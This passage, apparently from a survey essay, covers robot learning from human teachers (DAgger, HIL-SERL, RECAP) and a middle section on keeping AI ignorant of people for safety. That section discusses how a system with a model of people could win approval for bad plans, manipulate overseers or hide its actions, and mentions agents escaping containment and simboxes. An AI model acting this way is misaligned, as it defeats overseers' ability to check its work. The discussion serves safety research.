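| Actions before first reaching any of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
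| Tasks learned in total | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Tasks learned about the blue light | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Tasks learned about opening the lid | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Starting states, out of five, from which it could later open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| Actions it later needed to turn the light blue | 2.66 | 1.69 |

With a teacher, the robot Leonardo reached a goal about three times as fast as it did alone, and was later better at what the teacher had tried to teach. MIT Media Lab's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* describes the aim of the research as building agents that learn "more quickly, flexibly, and completely" by working with people. The experiment supports "quickly", but Leonardo learned a wider range of tasks alone, including some that no teacher had been aiming at.

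The comparison is also somewhat biased towards teaching, because most of the measures concern goals that the teachers knew about and the solo robot did not. When alone, Leonardo had no reason to prefer a blue light to any other colour. Even after learning with a teacher, it could open the lid from fewer than a third of the starting states. None of the nine teachers concentrated on the song, which was the hardest task, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether teaching helps with difficult skills. Six of the twelve differences tested were significant, three of them only at the 5% level. The overall pattern is plausible, but nine teachers are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

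### When a partner's example helps

A person can teach without giving a full demonstration, for example by drawing attention to the right object. Cakmak and colleagues compared several kinds of social learning with solo exploration. They used a second robot as the partner so they could control exactly what it demonstrated.

In their simulation, the learner had to find out which actions made a sound on which objects. There were 24 objects and 24 ways to poke or grasp them, so 576 combinations, and the learner could try only 28. After each demonstration, it became more likely to choose whatever it was copying. The researchers then trained a classifier on the learner's attempts and measured recall, the share of sound-making combinations that the classifier identified.

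| Kind of social learning | What the learner copies | When it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus enhancement | The partner's choice of object | Few objects make a sound |
| Emulation | The choice of object, but only after hearing a sound | Few objects make a sound and the partner often has another goal |
| Mimicking | The partner's action | Few actions make a sound |
| Imitation | Both the object and the action | Both are rare |

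Solo exploration did about as well as social learning when sounds were common, especially if the learner preferred objects and actions it had not tried recently. When at least half the objects made a sound, doubling the attempts raised recall to between 90% and 100% for both novelty-seeking and random exploration. A robot in such an environment can manage without a teacher if it has more time.

Social learning was much more useful when sounds were rare. If only one object in 24 can make a sound, and only with a quarter of the actions, six of the 576 combinations of object and action work. A learner that tries 28 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding any of them. When only one combination worked, even 116 attempts were often not enough to find it. A partner who picked up the right object could save the learner most of that search.

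The best way to copy also depended on what the partner was doing. If the partner usually had a different goal, the learner did better by copying only after it heard a sound. But it then ignored a partner who demonstrated the right action on a silent object. Similarly, if a tutor used an empty mug to show a robot how to pour, the robot would have to copy the movement before it saw any coffee.

When the partner shared the learner's goal, imitation had high recall throughout, but the learner experienced too few failures, so its classifier predicted sounds too often. Cakmak and colleagues therefore don't recommend imitation for everything. It also requires the partner to find both the right object and the right action, when pointing might be enough.

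A test on two physical robots, with only five runs per condition, gave similar results. In the hardest setting, where one object in four and about 3% of actions could make a sound, recall was 100% with mimicking and 20% with stimulus enhancement. The partner sent the learner a description of each demonstration, so the learner did not have to recognise it through a camera. The researchers left experiments with human partners for later.

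### Why copied behaviour drifts

The longer the task, the more damage a copied policy's drift can do. In Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the worst case for plain imitation is

C(π) ≤ C(π\*) + εT²

Here C is the expected total cost of an attempt of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The robot's policy is π and the expert's is π\*. ε is the probability that the robot chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would normally encounter.

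T is squared because it counts both the chances to make a mistake and the steps a mistake can spoil. At each of T steps, the robot goes wrong with probability ε. In the worst case, a wrong action puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it fails at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the T chances by ε and by the T steps gives εT².

If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10. The robot would complete about 90% of attempts without a mistake, but the rest could go very badly. If the first mistake ruined everything after it, the average extra loss would be about 4.9 rather than 10, because some mistakes happen near the end.

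Ross and colleagues reduce this problem with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first demonstrates the task, and the robot trains on the recordings. The robot then runs its own policy, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the robot reaches. The robot retrains on all the old and new examples, then runs the new policy for the expert to correct again. In early rounds the expert may also control the robot part of the time, so that the robot doesn't collect hundreds of examples of being stuck in one place.

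If the robot has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches by itself, the bound becomes

C(π) ≤ C(π\*) + uεT

The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, compared with 10 for plain imitation.

That hundredfold improvement depends on several conditions:

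- **The expert must be able to recover from the robot's mistakes.** A tutor can correct a mug that tilts too far, but not one that has shattered. If one mistake can ruin all 100 steps, u can be as high as 100, and the bound returns to 10.
- **The error rate must be low in the robot's own situations.** A robot that errs once in 1,000 steps on the tutor's neat recordings might err once in 100 when it holds the mug at an odd angle. With u = 1, the bound would then be 1.
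- **The training must go well enough.** DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and the simplest version assumes unlimited attempts in each round. It also assumes a loss function with a convenient mathematical shape (strongly convex), which training a neural network generally doesn't provide.

The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant that does not grow with T. On a short task, that constant could exceed 0.1, so the guarantee is more useful for showing how costs grow with T than for estimating the exact cost of one handover.

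Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person demonstrated how to steer a kart around a track floating in space. With plain imitation, more demonstrations did not help, because the person's laps were so similar that they contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off the track. With an earlier method that also trained in rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

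In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of each move. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that copied it had no example of what to do when Mario was right up against one, and he often got stuck. With DAgger, the program supplied those examples after the learner reached such positions. An expert can therefore be too skilful to show a beginner how to recover from mistakes, because it never makes them.

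More recent theory suggests that corrections may not always be necessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard form given earlier, the gap between the robot's performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to T rather than T², even if the expert never corrects the robot. The proof puts a limit on how often a whole attempt departs from what the expert would do, whereas the 2010 calculation starts from an error rate for single steps.

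This result also requires that the robot can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same policy throughout the task, and that the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation. Human tutors are rarely so consistent. If the expert's choices vary, the error can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to DAgger's. Foster and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game, but with experts they had trained by reinforcement learning. They think corrections probably do help in practice, for reasons that existing theory does not capture well.

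### What teachers cost and what they miss

DAgger takes a lot of work because an expert must supply a correct action at every step. One lap of the kart game produced about 1,000 examples at five per second, so 15 laps would take about 50 minutes. That is reasonable for one track, but a household robot needs many skills, and a tutor who has to correct the arm's movements five times a second will soon get tired. Tutors can also find it awkward to give the right steering command while the robot steers differently.

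Breazeal and Thomaz let their robot, Leonardo, explore alone, and a person could step in with a suggestion that took a few seconds. Some recent robots similarly combine demonstrations with practice. These methods require less work from the teacher, but they lose DAgger's guarantee, which depends on an expert saying what to do in the situations the robot reaches.

Teachers can also use a signal differently from the way the robot interprets it. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested the common assumption that rewards from people work like ordinary reinforcement learning rewards. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's 2006 doctoral thesis, found that people want to guide what the robot tries next, and that they use positive and negative feedback asymmetrically. If a tutor presses "good" to encourage a robot about to reach for the mug, the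 robot may instead learn to repeat whatever it did just before.

Leonardo's designers gave people a separate way to suggest actions, which should reduce this confusion. In the 2008 experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal also found that although teaching styles differed, teachers were strongly consistent in the kinds of help they gave and how often they gave it. Designers can plan for habits that most teachers share more easily than for random mistakes.

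People also leave things out because they have not noticed them. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) describes a small robot called Junior that learned what happened when it poked or grasped five objects. In one condition, Junior worked through 756 attempts, with the objects moved a quarter of an inch at a time. In the other, 14 people chose where to put the objects.

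People were good at teaching rare effects. Junior could open a box only when the box was in one orientation and a few positions, so people made small adjustments around those positions and gave fewer examples elsewhere. Classifiers trained on their examples predicted opening and rolling better than classifiers trained on the systematic attempts. But 29% of the people never noticed that a poke could tip some objects over, and most did not realise that Junior could grasp things very close to its body. One person's examples were also often too few to teach Junior everything. A robot that depended on a single teacher could therefore miss something it would have discovered alone within an afternoon.

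Even a patient, consistent tutor passes on the limits of their skill. If a tutor always overfills the mug, their corrections will teach the robot to overfill it too. DAgger's bounds on the robot's performance are only relative to the expert's, so better corrections do not resolve Silver and Sutton's objection to human data.

For much household work, though, matching a competent person would be enough. A guest who wants coffee does not need the robot to invent a new way of passing a mug, and may prefer the familiar one. Tutoring also lets people show what they want from the robot, and taking part may affect how much they trust it. The argument for a tutor is much weaker for a job that nobody does well, because the tutor has no good example to give.

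## The case for keeping the agent ignorant of people as a safety measure

When a tutor teaches a robot to hand over a mug, the robot also learns something about how people reach, what they notice and what they tolerate. Some AI safety researchers would prefer that an advanced system never learned this, and would accept a less capable system if it was also less able to deceive people. Silver and Sutton also want less human data, but their reason is that they think it limits what an agent can do.

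### Ignorance and containment

People confuse ignorance with containment, probably because a sealed simulator can provide both. Ignorance means the system has no model of people, so it can't predict how they think, choose or react, while containment means it can't affect them, however accurate its model of them is.

| | Contained | Able to reach people |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant of people | The isolated kitchen robot, still in its simulator | The same robot on its first day at work |
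| Knows about people | A language model in a locked test environment | A language model with email and internet access |

An ignorant robot can still be dangerous: the kitchen robot might pour boiling water over a guest's hand because it doesn't know what a hand is. Ignorance makes deliberate deception harder but doesn't prevent accidents like this. Containment prevents both, but only as long as it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated reached outside systems. An escaped system that already understands people can more easily talk someone into helping it, so ignorance could limit the damage when containment fails.

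### Kumar and Garrabrant's argument

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for caution about human models in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

After a quick look, people may approve a plan that they would not want on reflection. A human model captures how people make such judgments, so a system with a good model can aim for approval even when the plan is bad. A robot that learns to please its raters has the same problem on a smaller scale.

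Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about independent checks. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers first run the AGI on data from imaginary cities, some outlandish, and the designs look sensible. They would trust these designs more if the AGI had no model of humans, because it would then know more about what makes a transit system good than about what makes one look good.

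Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. If good designs always look good, then

P(good | looks good) = g / (g + (1 − g)f)

Here g is the share of the system's designs that are good, and f is the probability that a bad design looks good to the engineers. Suppose g is 0.1. If the system knows nothing about the engineers, f might be 0.05, and a design that looks good to them has a 69% chance of being good. If the system has learned what engineers like to see, f might be 0.5, and the chance falls to 18%.

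These numbers are invented, and they assume that both systems produce good designs equally often. A system that understands commuters might produce good designs far more often. If g rose to 0.8, a design that passed would have an 89% chance of being good even with f at 0.5. The inspection would still be a weaker check, but the engineers might reasonably choose that system. The argument is therefore strongest when people can't tell in advance how good a system's work is, which is also when they most need the inspection.

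A system without a human model can still produce designs that fool the engineers who inspect them. If the engineers keep adjusting the system until its designs look right, they gradually select for designs that look right to them, even if those designs are flawed. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure on a system that uses a human model, because it acts only when engineers revise the system. An engineer who keeps revising a robot's reward applies the same kind of pressure.

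Their next argument is that even a team with a sound theory of safe AI might implement it badly, and a faulty system that knows what people care about could do worse things than one that doesn't. They give the example of a plus sign that should have been a minus. The mistake might make a system designed to solve puzzles avoid solving them, but it might make a system designed to satisfy human preferences work to frustrate them.

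Knowing which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook would help a system that wanted to hide what it was doing. Bugs could also lead to manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system that models people accurately is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them, so a fairly small error might turn the first into the second. They also see a security risk, because other actors could threaten human values to influence a system that cares about those values.

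Two further arguments apply if modelling people means simulating something like a person. The simulated person might be able to suffer, and the system might mistreat it without anyone noticing. The model might also contain parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people increases this risk only slightly.

They didn't claim that these arguments were decisive. They complained that almost all engineering-focused safety research at the time assumed a human model, so hardly anyone was testing the alternative. They also thought developers should decide early whether to use a human model, because it is best done very well or not at all.

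The case for keeping an agent ignorant of people gets stronger as the agent becomes able to do work that people can't easily check. Most of it matters little for a robot that only carries mugs, because the robot has no plans to hide and its owner can see whether the coffee arrived.

### What ignorance costs

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, disagreed with much of this in written comments and then in a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021. He mainly objects that ignorance makes a system less useful. He treats instructions as bits of information, each of which halves the number of ways the system might behave. Picking one behaviour out of about a million takes 20 bits. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" provides only a few, and most of the rest must come from information about what people want. A system that has that information and interprets it correctly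 already understands people very well.

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is hard to specify a complicated task, and only that task, for a system that can't work out what the instructions mean. They also point out that the task itself contains information about people. A transit system is designed for people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. Similarly, a robot in a kitchen that had never encountered a person could learn roughly how big a hand is from a mug's handle, and roughly how tall the kitchen's users are from the counter.

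Keeping the agent ignorant of people also rules out some kinds of oversight. People can judge a system by its results alone, or they can also examine its reasoning and reward the steps they approve of. Judging the reasoning should catch problems earlier, but it teaches the system what its overseers approve of. Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, but during the conversation he accepted that feedback on reasoning adds to it. He guessed that the increase would be tenfold for a physics system, though he said he had made that number up, and about 1% for a sales system, which already has to model people.

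If overseers reward only results, the system has to work out for itself how to reason, and it may develop methods that people can't follow. Garrabrant accepted that this danger is real but thought it was different in kind from the danger of manipulation. He wasn't sure which was greater, so he wanted researchers to work on both.

By then he also had a new reason for avoiding human models. He was pessimistic about distinguishing honest from manipulative reasoning about people, but thought it might be feasible to tell whether a system is thinking about people at all. An inspector who found any human model inside a physics system could shut the system down without working out what the model was for. Inspecting a system doesn't teach it anything unless someone uses the findings to train it.

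Shah agreed that a system without human models would probably be the safer choice if it was only somewhat smarter than people. He was more worried about a vastly smarter one, which might seek more resources and so have a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly and act against them. Its early ignorance would no longer protect anyone, and nobody would have taught it to help people. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to keep AI ignorant forever.

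They also disagreed about strategy. Shah thought the research would matter mainly if one developer got far ahead or if developers coordinated very closely, because a developer that leaves out human models has to compete with others that don't. Both men thought a plan based on keeping the agent ignorant of people was unlikely to work. Shah preferred to improve human oversight, which he thought had a much better chance. Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight too, so he saw more value in exploring a neglected alternative.

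### A system that only does science

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a design of this kind, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine the network's computations with transparency tools to check that it wasn't modeling any other subject. Such a system could be very valuable without modeling people, for example by working out how proteins fold.

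Systems that are ignorant of people already exist for narrow tasks. Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, but doubted that a system could learn to reason well about science in general without learning from people. One obstacle is that scientific papers are full of people persuading other people, so an agent kept strictly ignorant of people would have to learn from equations, simulators and proof checkers. Even AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, started from human proofs.

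Hubinger did not think restricting a model's subject matter would be enough, because a model that reasons only about engineering could still build another that reasons about people. He also expected STEM systems at the limit of capability to have goals that conflict with human ones. Developers would therefore have to use transparency tools to check that the model either pursues no goals or pursues only its current task. He hoped this would be easier if the model never had to represent a person, because modelling an agent may make a system more like one.

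STEM AI also can't help make AI safe for people, because that requires thinking about people. Hubinger worried that it could speed up technology, including AI development, without improving anyone's ability to control the result. A STEM AI might design a much better robot gripper, but another system would have to learn to use it around guests.

### Worlds whose inhabitants do not know of ours

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes a different kind of ignorance, in which agents have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Cannell would raise human-level agents in simulated worlds, called simboxes, to find out which designs produce agents that care about others. These worlds would have magic in place of most technology. Near the end of a run, the most successful agent might have to choose between keeping power permanently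 and giving up its own life to bring all the others back to life.

Panels of people would score how altruistic each agent was. The agents wouldn't know about the judges or be trained on the scores, so they couldn't learn to perform for the judges. In general, information would only flow out of the simulation. If an agent seemed risky, perhaps only its score would leave.

Cannell calls the idea that such agents would hack their way out "just bad sci-fi". He argues that what an agent can do depends on what it has had the chance to learn. If Einstein had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, but more likely a farmer. Cannell concedes that a superintelligence with enormous computing power might infer roughly what the outside world is like from very little evidence, but he expects people to notice anything using that much computation.

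Cannell is more worried about religion. An agent that believes a god will reward it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it cares about others. He would therefore design worlds without divine judgement of altruism, or with gods who judge by irrelevant rules. He notes that this may be difficult, since people have repeatedly come to believe in such judgement.

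Although these agents would know nothing about our world, they would know a great deal about minds, because they would grow up among others much like themselves, learning to cooperate and compete. Cannell also wants them to learn what others value. An agent that escaped would have to learn about the internet, but it might already know how to win someone's trust. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation therefore applies much more to simboxes than to STEM AI.

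The isolation would also be incomplete. Cannell's simplest simbox is a text adventure run by a language model, and such models learn from human writing. He suggests that people might enter a world as characters to guide the agents early on. The designers would pick the best-scoring designs for the next round, so the scores would shape later agents even if no agent saw them.

The more a simulated world resembles ours, the better an agent's behavior there should predict its behavior here, but the more the agent can learn about us. An agent that gives up magical power to save a village in a fantasy world might still behave badly when put in charge of a company. If developers then trained the winning design on real data so that it could do useful work, it would stop being ignorant of people just as it began to affect them.

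### Isolation as an experimental control

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed isolating a machine to test whether it is conscious. A language model can talk convincingly about pain because it has read what people write about it, so its words are weak evidence that it feels anything. Researchers using the AI Consciousness Test, which Schneider developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, would therefore keep the system away from the internet and from human talk about consciousness during development. They would then test whether it could grasp ideas such as swapping bodies with someone or surviving the death of its body. In the most demanding version, it would have to come up with such ideas unprompted.

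If an isolated system began to wonder whether it could exist without its body, it couldn't be repeating what people had written. If it never did, that would mean much less, since a baby wouldn't wonder about this either.

It is hard to isolate a system this thoroughly and still talk to it. The examiners need to share a language with it, and even words such as "feel" and "seem" carry human ideas about experience. Ordinary language models are trained on far too much human writing to qualify. The fully isolated kitchen robot would meet the requirement, but it couldn't understand the examiners' questions.

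David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raised a different objection in 2021, which they call the audience problem. The test is for people who worry that a machine might behave as if it were conscious without being so, perhaps because it has the wrong kind of internal structure. Those people should also suspect that a machine with the wrong structure could pass the test, for example by reasoning its way to the idea of a separable mind without feeling anything. Udell and Schwitzgebel still consider the test progress, because it could persuade people with certain views of consciousness, perhaps in combination with other tests.

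To test a system that speaks fluently, researchers would have to remove one subject from its training and keep the rest. Researchers have tried this with other subjects in language models.

### Building ignorance by filtering data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that knew little about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), with and without filtering the data. As a precaution, they tested the models' knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

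Their strong filter removed any training document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. Another language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version sent the suspicious documents from the final phase to a classifier and kept those labeled harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

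The original multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

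O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, scrambles how a trained model processes a subject. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, while the filtered models stayed as ignorant as before. Preventing a model from learning something seems to be much easier than making it forget.

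The resistance has limits, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a few thousand more steps would cost little. They think attackers would have more trouble obtaining good training text, since the dataset and tests used in the study had cost over $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models could also use the missing facts when someone supplied them. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the question came with the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied text. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore soon find the facts it lacks.

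Later work suggests that filtering can be more precise, but also that researchers should be careful about what it proves. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, which damaged other abilities less than filtering whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and in the largest models it slowed learning in the medical domain by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

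All of these methods depend on finding the text to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at scale as the critical difficulty. It develops a method that directs unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of the network's weights, which developers can then delete. It reports that related methods have worked even when only half of the harmful examples were labelled, a level at which ordinary filtering would fail.

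*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why filtered models resist retraining. If a filter removes every harmful document, then

I(D; θ) = 0

Here D is the set of removed documents, θ is the trained model's weights, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. A value of zero means the weights contain no trace of those particular documents. But the model may have learned related things from harmless text, and the equation doesn't measure how easily it could learn the rest. The paper finds that which of the *Deep Ignorance* models recovers fastest can depend on the coordinates used in the attack, roughly the way the weights are represented during retraining. The missing information may therefore only partly explain why those models were slow to recover.

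### Keeping a robot ignorant of people

Removing people from a model's training data would be far harder than removing a branch of biology. Facts about dangerous viruses appear in a small share of documents, but people wrote all the documents and appear in most of them. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Much of what a system knows about people is probably more like a general tendency than a list of facts.

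A developer who wanted an agent to be truly ignorant of people would do better to start without human data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Training in simulation already works for teaching robots to walk, but makers of robots that handle objects would have to give up the web-trained models they usually start from, and the robots would be much less useful without them.

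Even then, the robot would stay ignorant of people only as long as its job allowed. It might never learn much about them while stacking crates in an empty warehouse, but if it served coffee, it would get evidence about them from its first guest, much as the filtered models got the missing facts from an abstract. Its maker could stop it from updating its weights and erase its memory every night, but it could still use what it observed during the day. It would also forget guests' requests, such as to pour more slowly, by the next morning.

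## Whether human teaching speeds up a robot's learning or limits it

Silver and Sutton expect human data to limit what a machine can learn, while Breazeal and Thomaz expected a human teacher to speed up its learning. Both can be right about the same robot, since a tutor might get it to its first successful handover within an hour but leave it with the tutor's slow way of moving. Since 2024, several teams have tested this on physical arms by keeping the task the same and changing where the training data came from or how the robot used it. The best results came from robots that learned from people first and then practised. An arm that practised without demonstrations or corrections never completed any of its three tasks.

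### What practice costs on a real arm

Each attempt on a real arm takes as long as the task. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had robots fold cardboard boxes, among other tasks, and allowed 600 seconds per box. Each round of practice consisted of 960 attempts, which would take 160 hours of robot time if every attempt used the full 600 seconds.

Practice can also break things. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to fit a memory card and a solid-state drive into a computer motherboard, where a careless push can damage the contact pins. They put a separate controller between the policy and the motors to keep the arms safe while they tried random actions.

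After each attempt, the parts have to go back where they started. Luo and colleagues scripted a return movement for some tasks and had a person reset the others. A kitchen robot that spills coffee has to wait until someone wipes the counter and refills the mug.

Rare rewards are probably the biggest problem. Suppose a handover requires the robot to grip the mug, carry it to the guest and let go at the right moment. If random movement gets each of these right once in 100 tries, the robot will succeed about once in a million attempts. At 30 seconds per attempt, it would work day and night for almost a year before its first reward, whereas a tutor could show it a success in half a minute.

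### Practising in a simulator

Simulated practice avoids most of these problems, but the simulator's physics never quite matches the real kitchen. Engineers deal with this by giving each simulated kitchen random values for the friction of the china, the weight of the mug, the delay between a command and the movement, and the lighting. A policy that works across the whole range of values has a good chance of working in the real kitchen, as long as the real values fall within that range.

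This robustness has a price. To hold a mug between two fingers, the robot has to squeeze with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ

The force each finger must apply to hold a mug depends on the mug's mass and the friction coefficient, which is lower for slippery surfaces. For a 0.4 kg mug, each finger needs to apply about 3.3 newtons if the coefficient is 0.6 and 9.8 newtons if it is 0.2. A robot that can't tell which mug it has must always squeeze hard enough for the slippery one, which is three times the force the other needs. A china mug can withstand that force, but a paper cup might not. The robot could instead learn to feel the mug slipping and tighten its grip, if the simulator models slipping well enough.

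Randomisation also covers only what the engineers thought to vary, which might not include a guest's long sleeves. Walking suits this approach because the manufacturer knows the robot's body well and the simulator can score each step exactly. Cloth, liquids and cables are much harder to simulate. One of Luo and colleagues' robots used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower without toppling the tower. The whip's motion is very hard to predict because it bends and pushes against the air, but the robot learned to do this on a real tower in 1.25 hours, starting from 30 demonstrations.

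Robots can transfer some object-handling skills from simulation to the real world. *KnowDemo* (2026) used videos of people to generate simulated demonstrations, then fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, only on these demonstrations. On a real robot, the policies succeeded in 50–70% of 20 trials per task, on tasks such as pushing a door shut or putting an object down and closing a drawer. They failed when something hid the object, or when the microwave or cabinet was far from its simulated positions. These failures have more to do with what the robot had seen in training than with errors in the simulated physics. The policies also relied heavily on human input, through both the videos and the pretrained model.

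A simulator can learn from video. *XPACE* (2026), from the robotics arm of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, describes a network that controls the company's IRON humanoid and can also predict what the robot's camera will see. The team added short detours to expert demonstrations, in which the hand moved off course and came back, and the network generated video of each detour. These recovery examples made up 8% of the data in a further round of training.

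| Task (20 trials before and 20 after) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a basket | 80% | 90% |
| Pour water from a bottle | 50% | 95% |
| Hand a cola to a person | 55% | 75% |

The detours served the same purpose as a DAgger tutor, who shows the robot how to recover from its mistakes. But the improved policy also had more training than the old one, which could explain some of the gain. The robot also did not practise in the simulator, because a formula set each detour.

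### Letting a person take over during practice

Luo and colleagues call their system HIL-SERL, short for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning. It combines demonstrations, practice and corrections. To teach an arm to insert a memory card, for example, they would proceed as follows:

1. **Teach the reward.** An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The robot gets a reward only when the classifier detects a finished task.
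2. **Demonstrate.** The operator completes the task 20 to 30 times.
3. **Practise.** The robot tries for itself while its policy keeps updating. Half of each training batch comes from the human examples and half from practice.
4. **Take over.** When the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo, the operator steers it with a 3D mouse for a few steps. The system adds the correction to both sets of data, but it adds the robot's own actions only to the practice data.
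5. **Withdraw.** The operator takes over less often as the robot improves, and finally not at all.

In DAgger, the robot copies the corrections. HIL-SERL uses them as evidence about which actions lead to reward. For each situation s and action a, it learns a value Q(s, a), the discounted reward it expects from then on, by moving its estimate toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the current step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Each step's estimate depends on the next step's estimate, so the reward for finishing the task gradually spreads back to earlier actions. Because later rewards count for less, the robot will come to choose a shorter route than the operator's if it finds one.

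The operator has to keep the corrections short. Luo and colleagues warn that if a person keeps taking over for long stretches and guiding the robot to success, the robot overestimates how well it is doing, and training can become unstable.

They compared this with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. The HG-DAgger policies had the same number of practice episodes and roughly the same number of corrections, but learned only by copying the person. The table shows five of the tasks, with 100 test trials for each policy.

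| Task | Training time | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, copying | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
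| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

This is good evidence that copying people limits a robot more than learning from them does. Both policies had similar human help, but the one that could optimise for reward was faster and more reliable. However, the same team built the new system and supplied the corrections for both policies, which weakens the comparison. It also provides little evidence about broad ability, since each policy learned one task within a small workspace.

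Luo and colleagues then removed the human help from three of the tasks:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Practice after 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pan task supports both sides. Without demonstrations, the robot never learned to flip the object. When it only copied demonstrations, it succeeded 47% of the time with 20 of them and 46% with 200, so the extra teaching didn't help. With both demonstrations and practice, it succeeded every time.

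A score of 0% after limited practice doesn't prove that the robot could never learn alone. The robot failed even with some human help. People had steered the arm to train its reward classifier, and part of its vision network had learned from a large collection of labelled photographs.

### RECAP

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, applied a similar mixture to a large vision-language-action model, π\*0.6. Their method is called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then added demonstrations of the target task, such as making espresso.

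The robot then makes coffee, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to prevent or repair a mistake. A second network learns from all this data to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Its prediction, written as a negative number, is the value V of the current situation. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty. RECAP judges an action by its advantage:

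A = R + V(later) − V(now)

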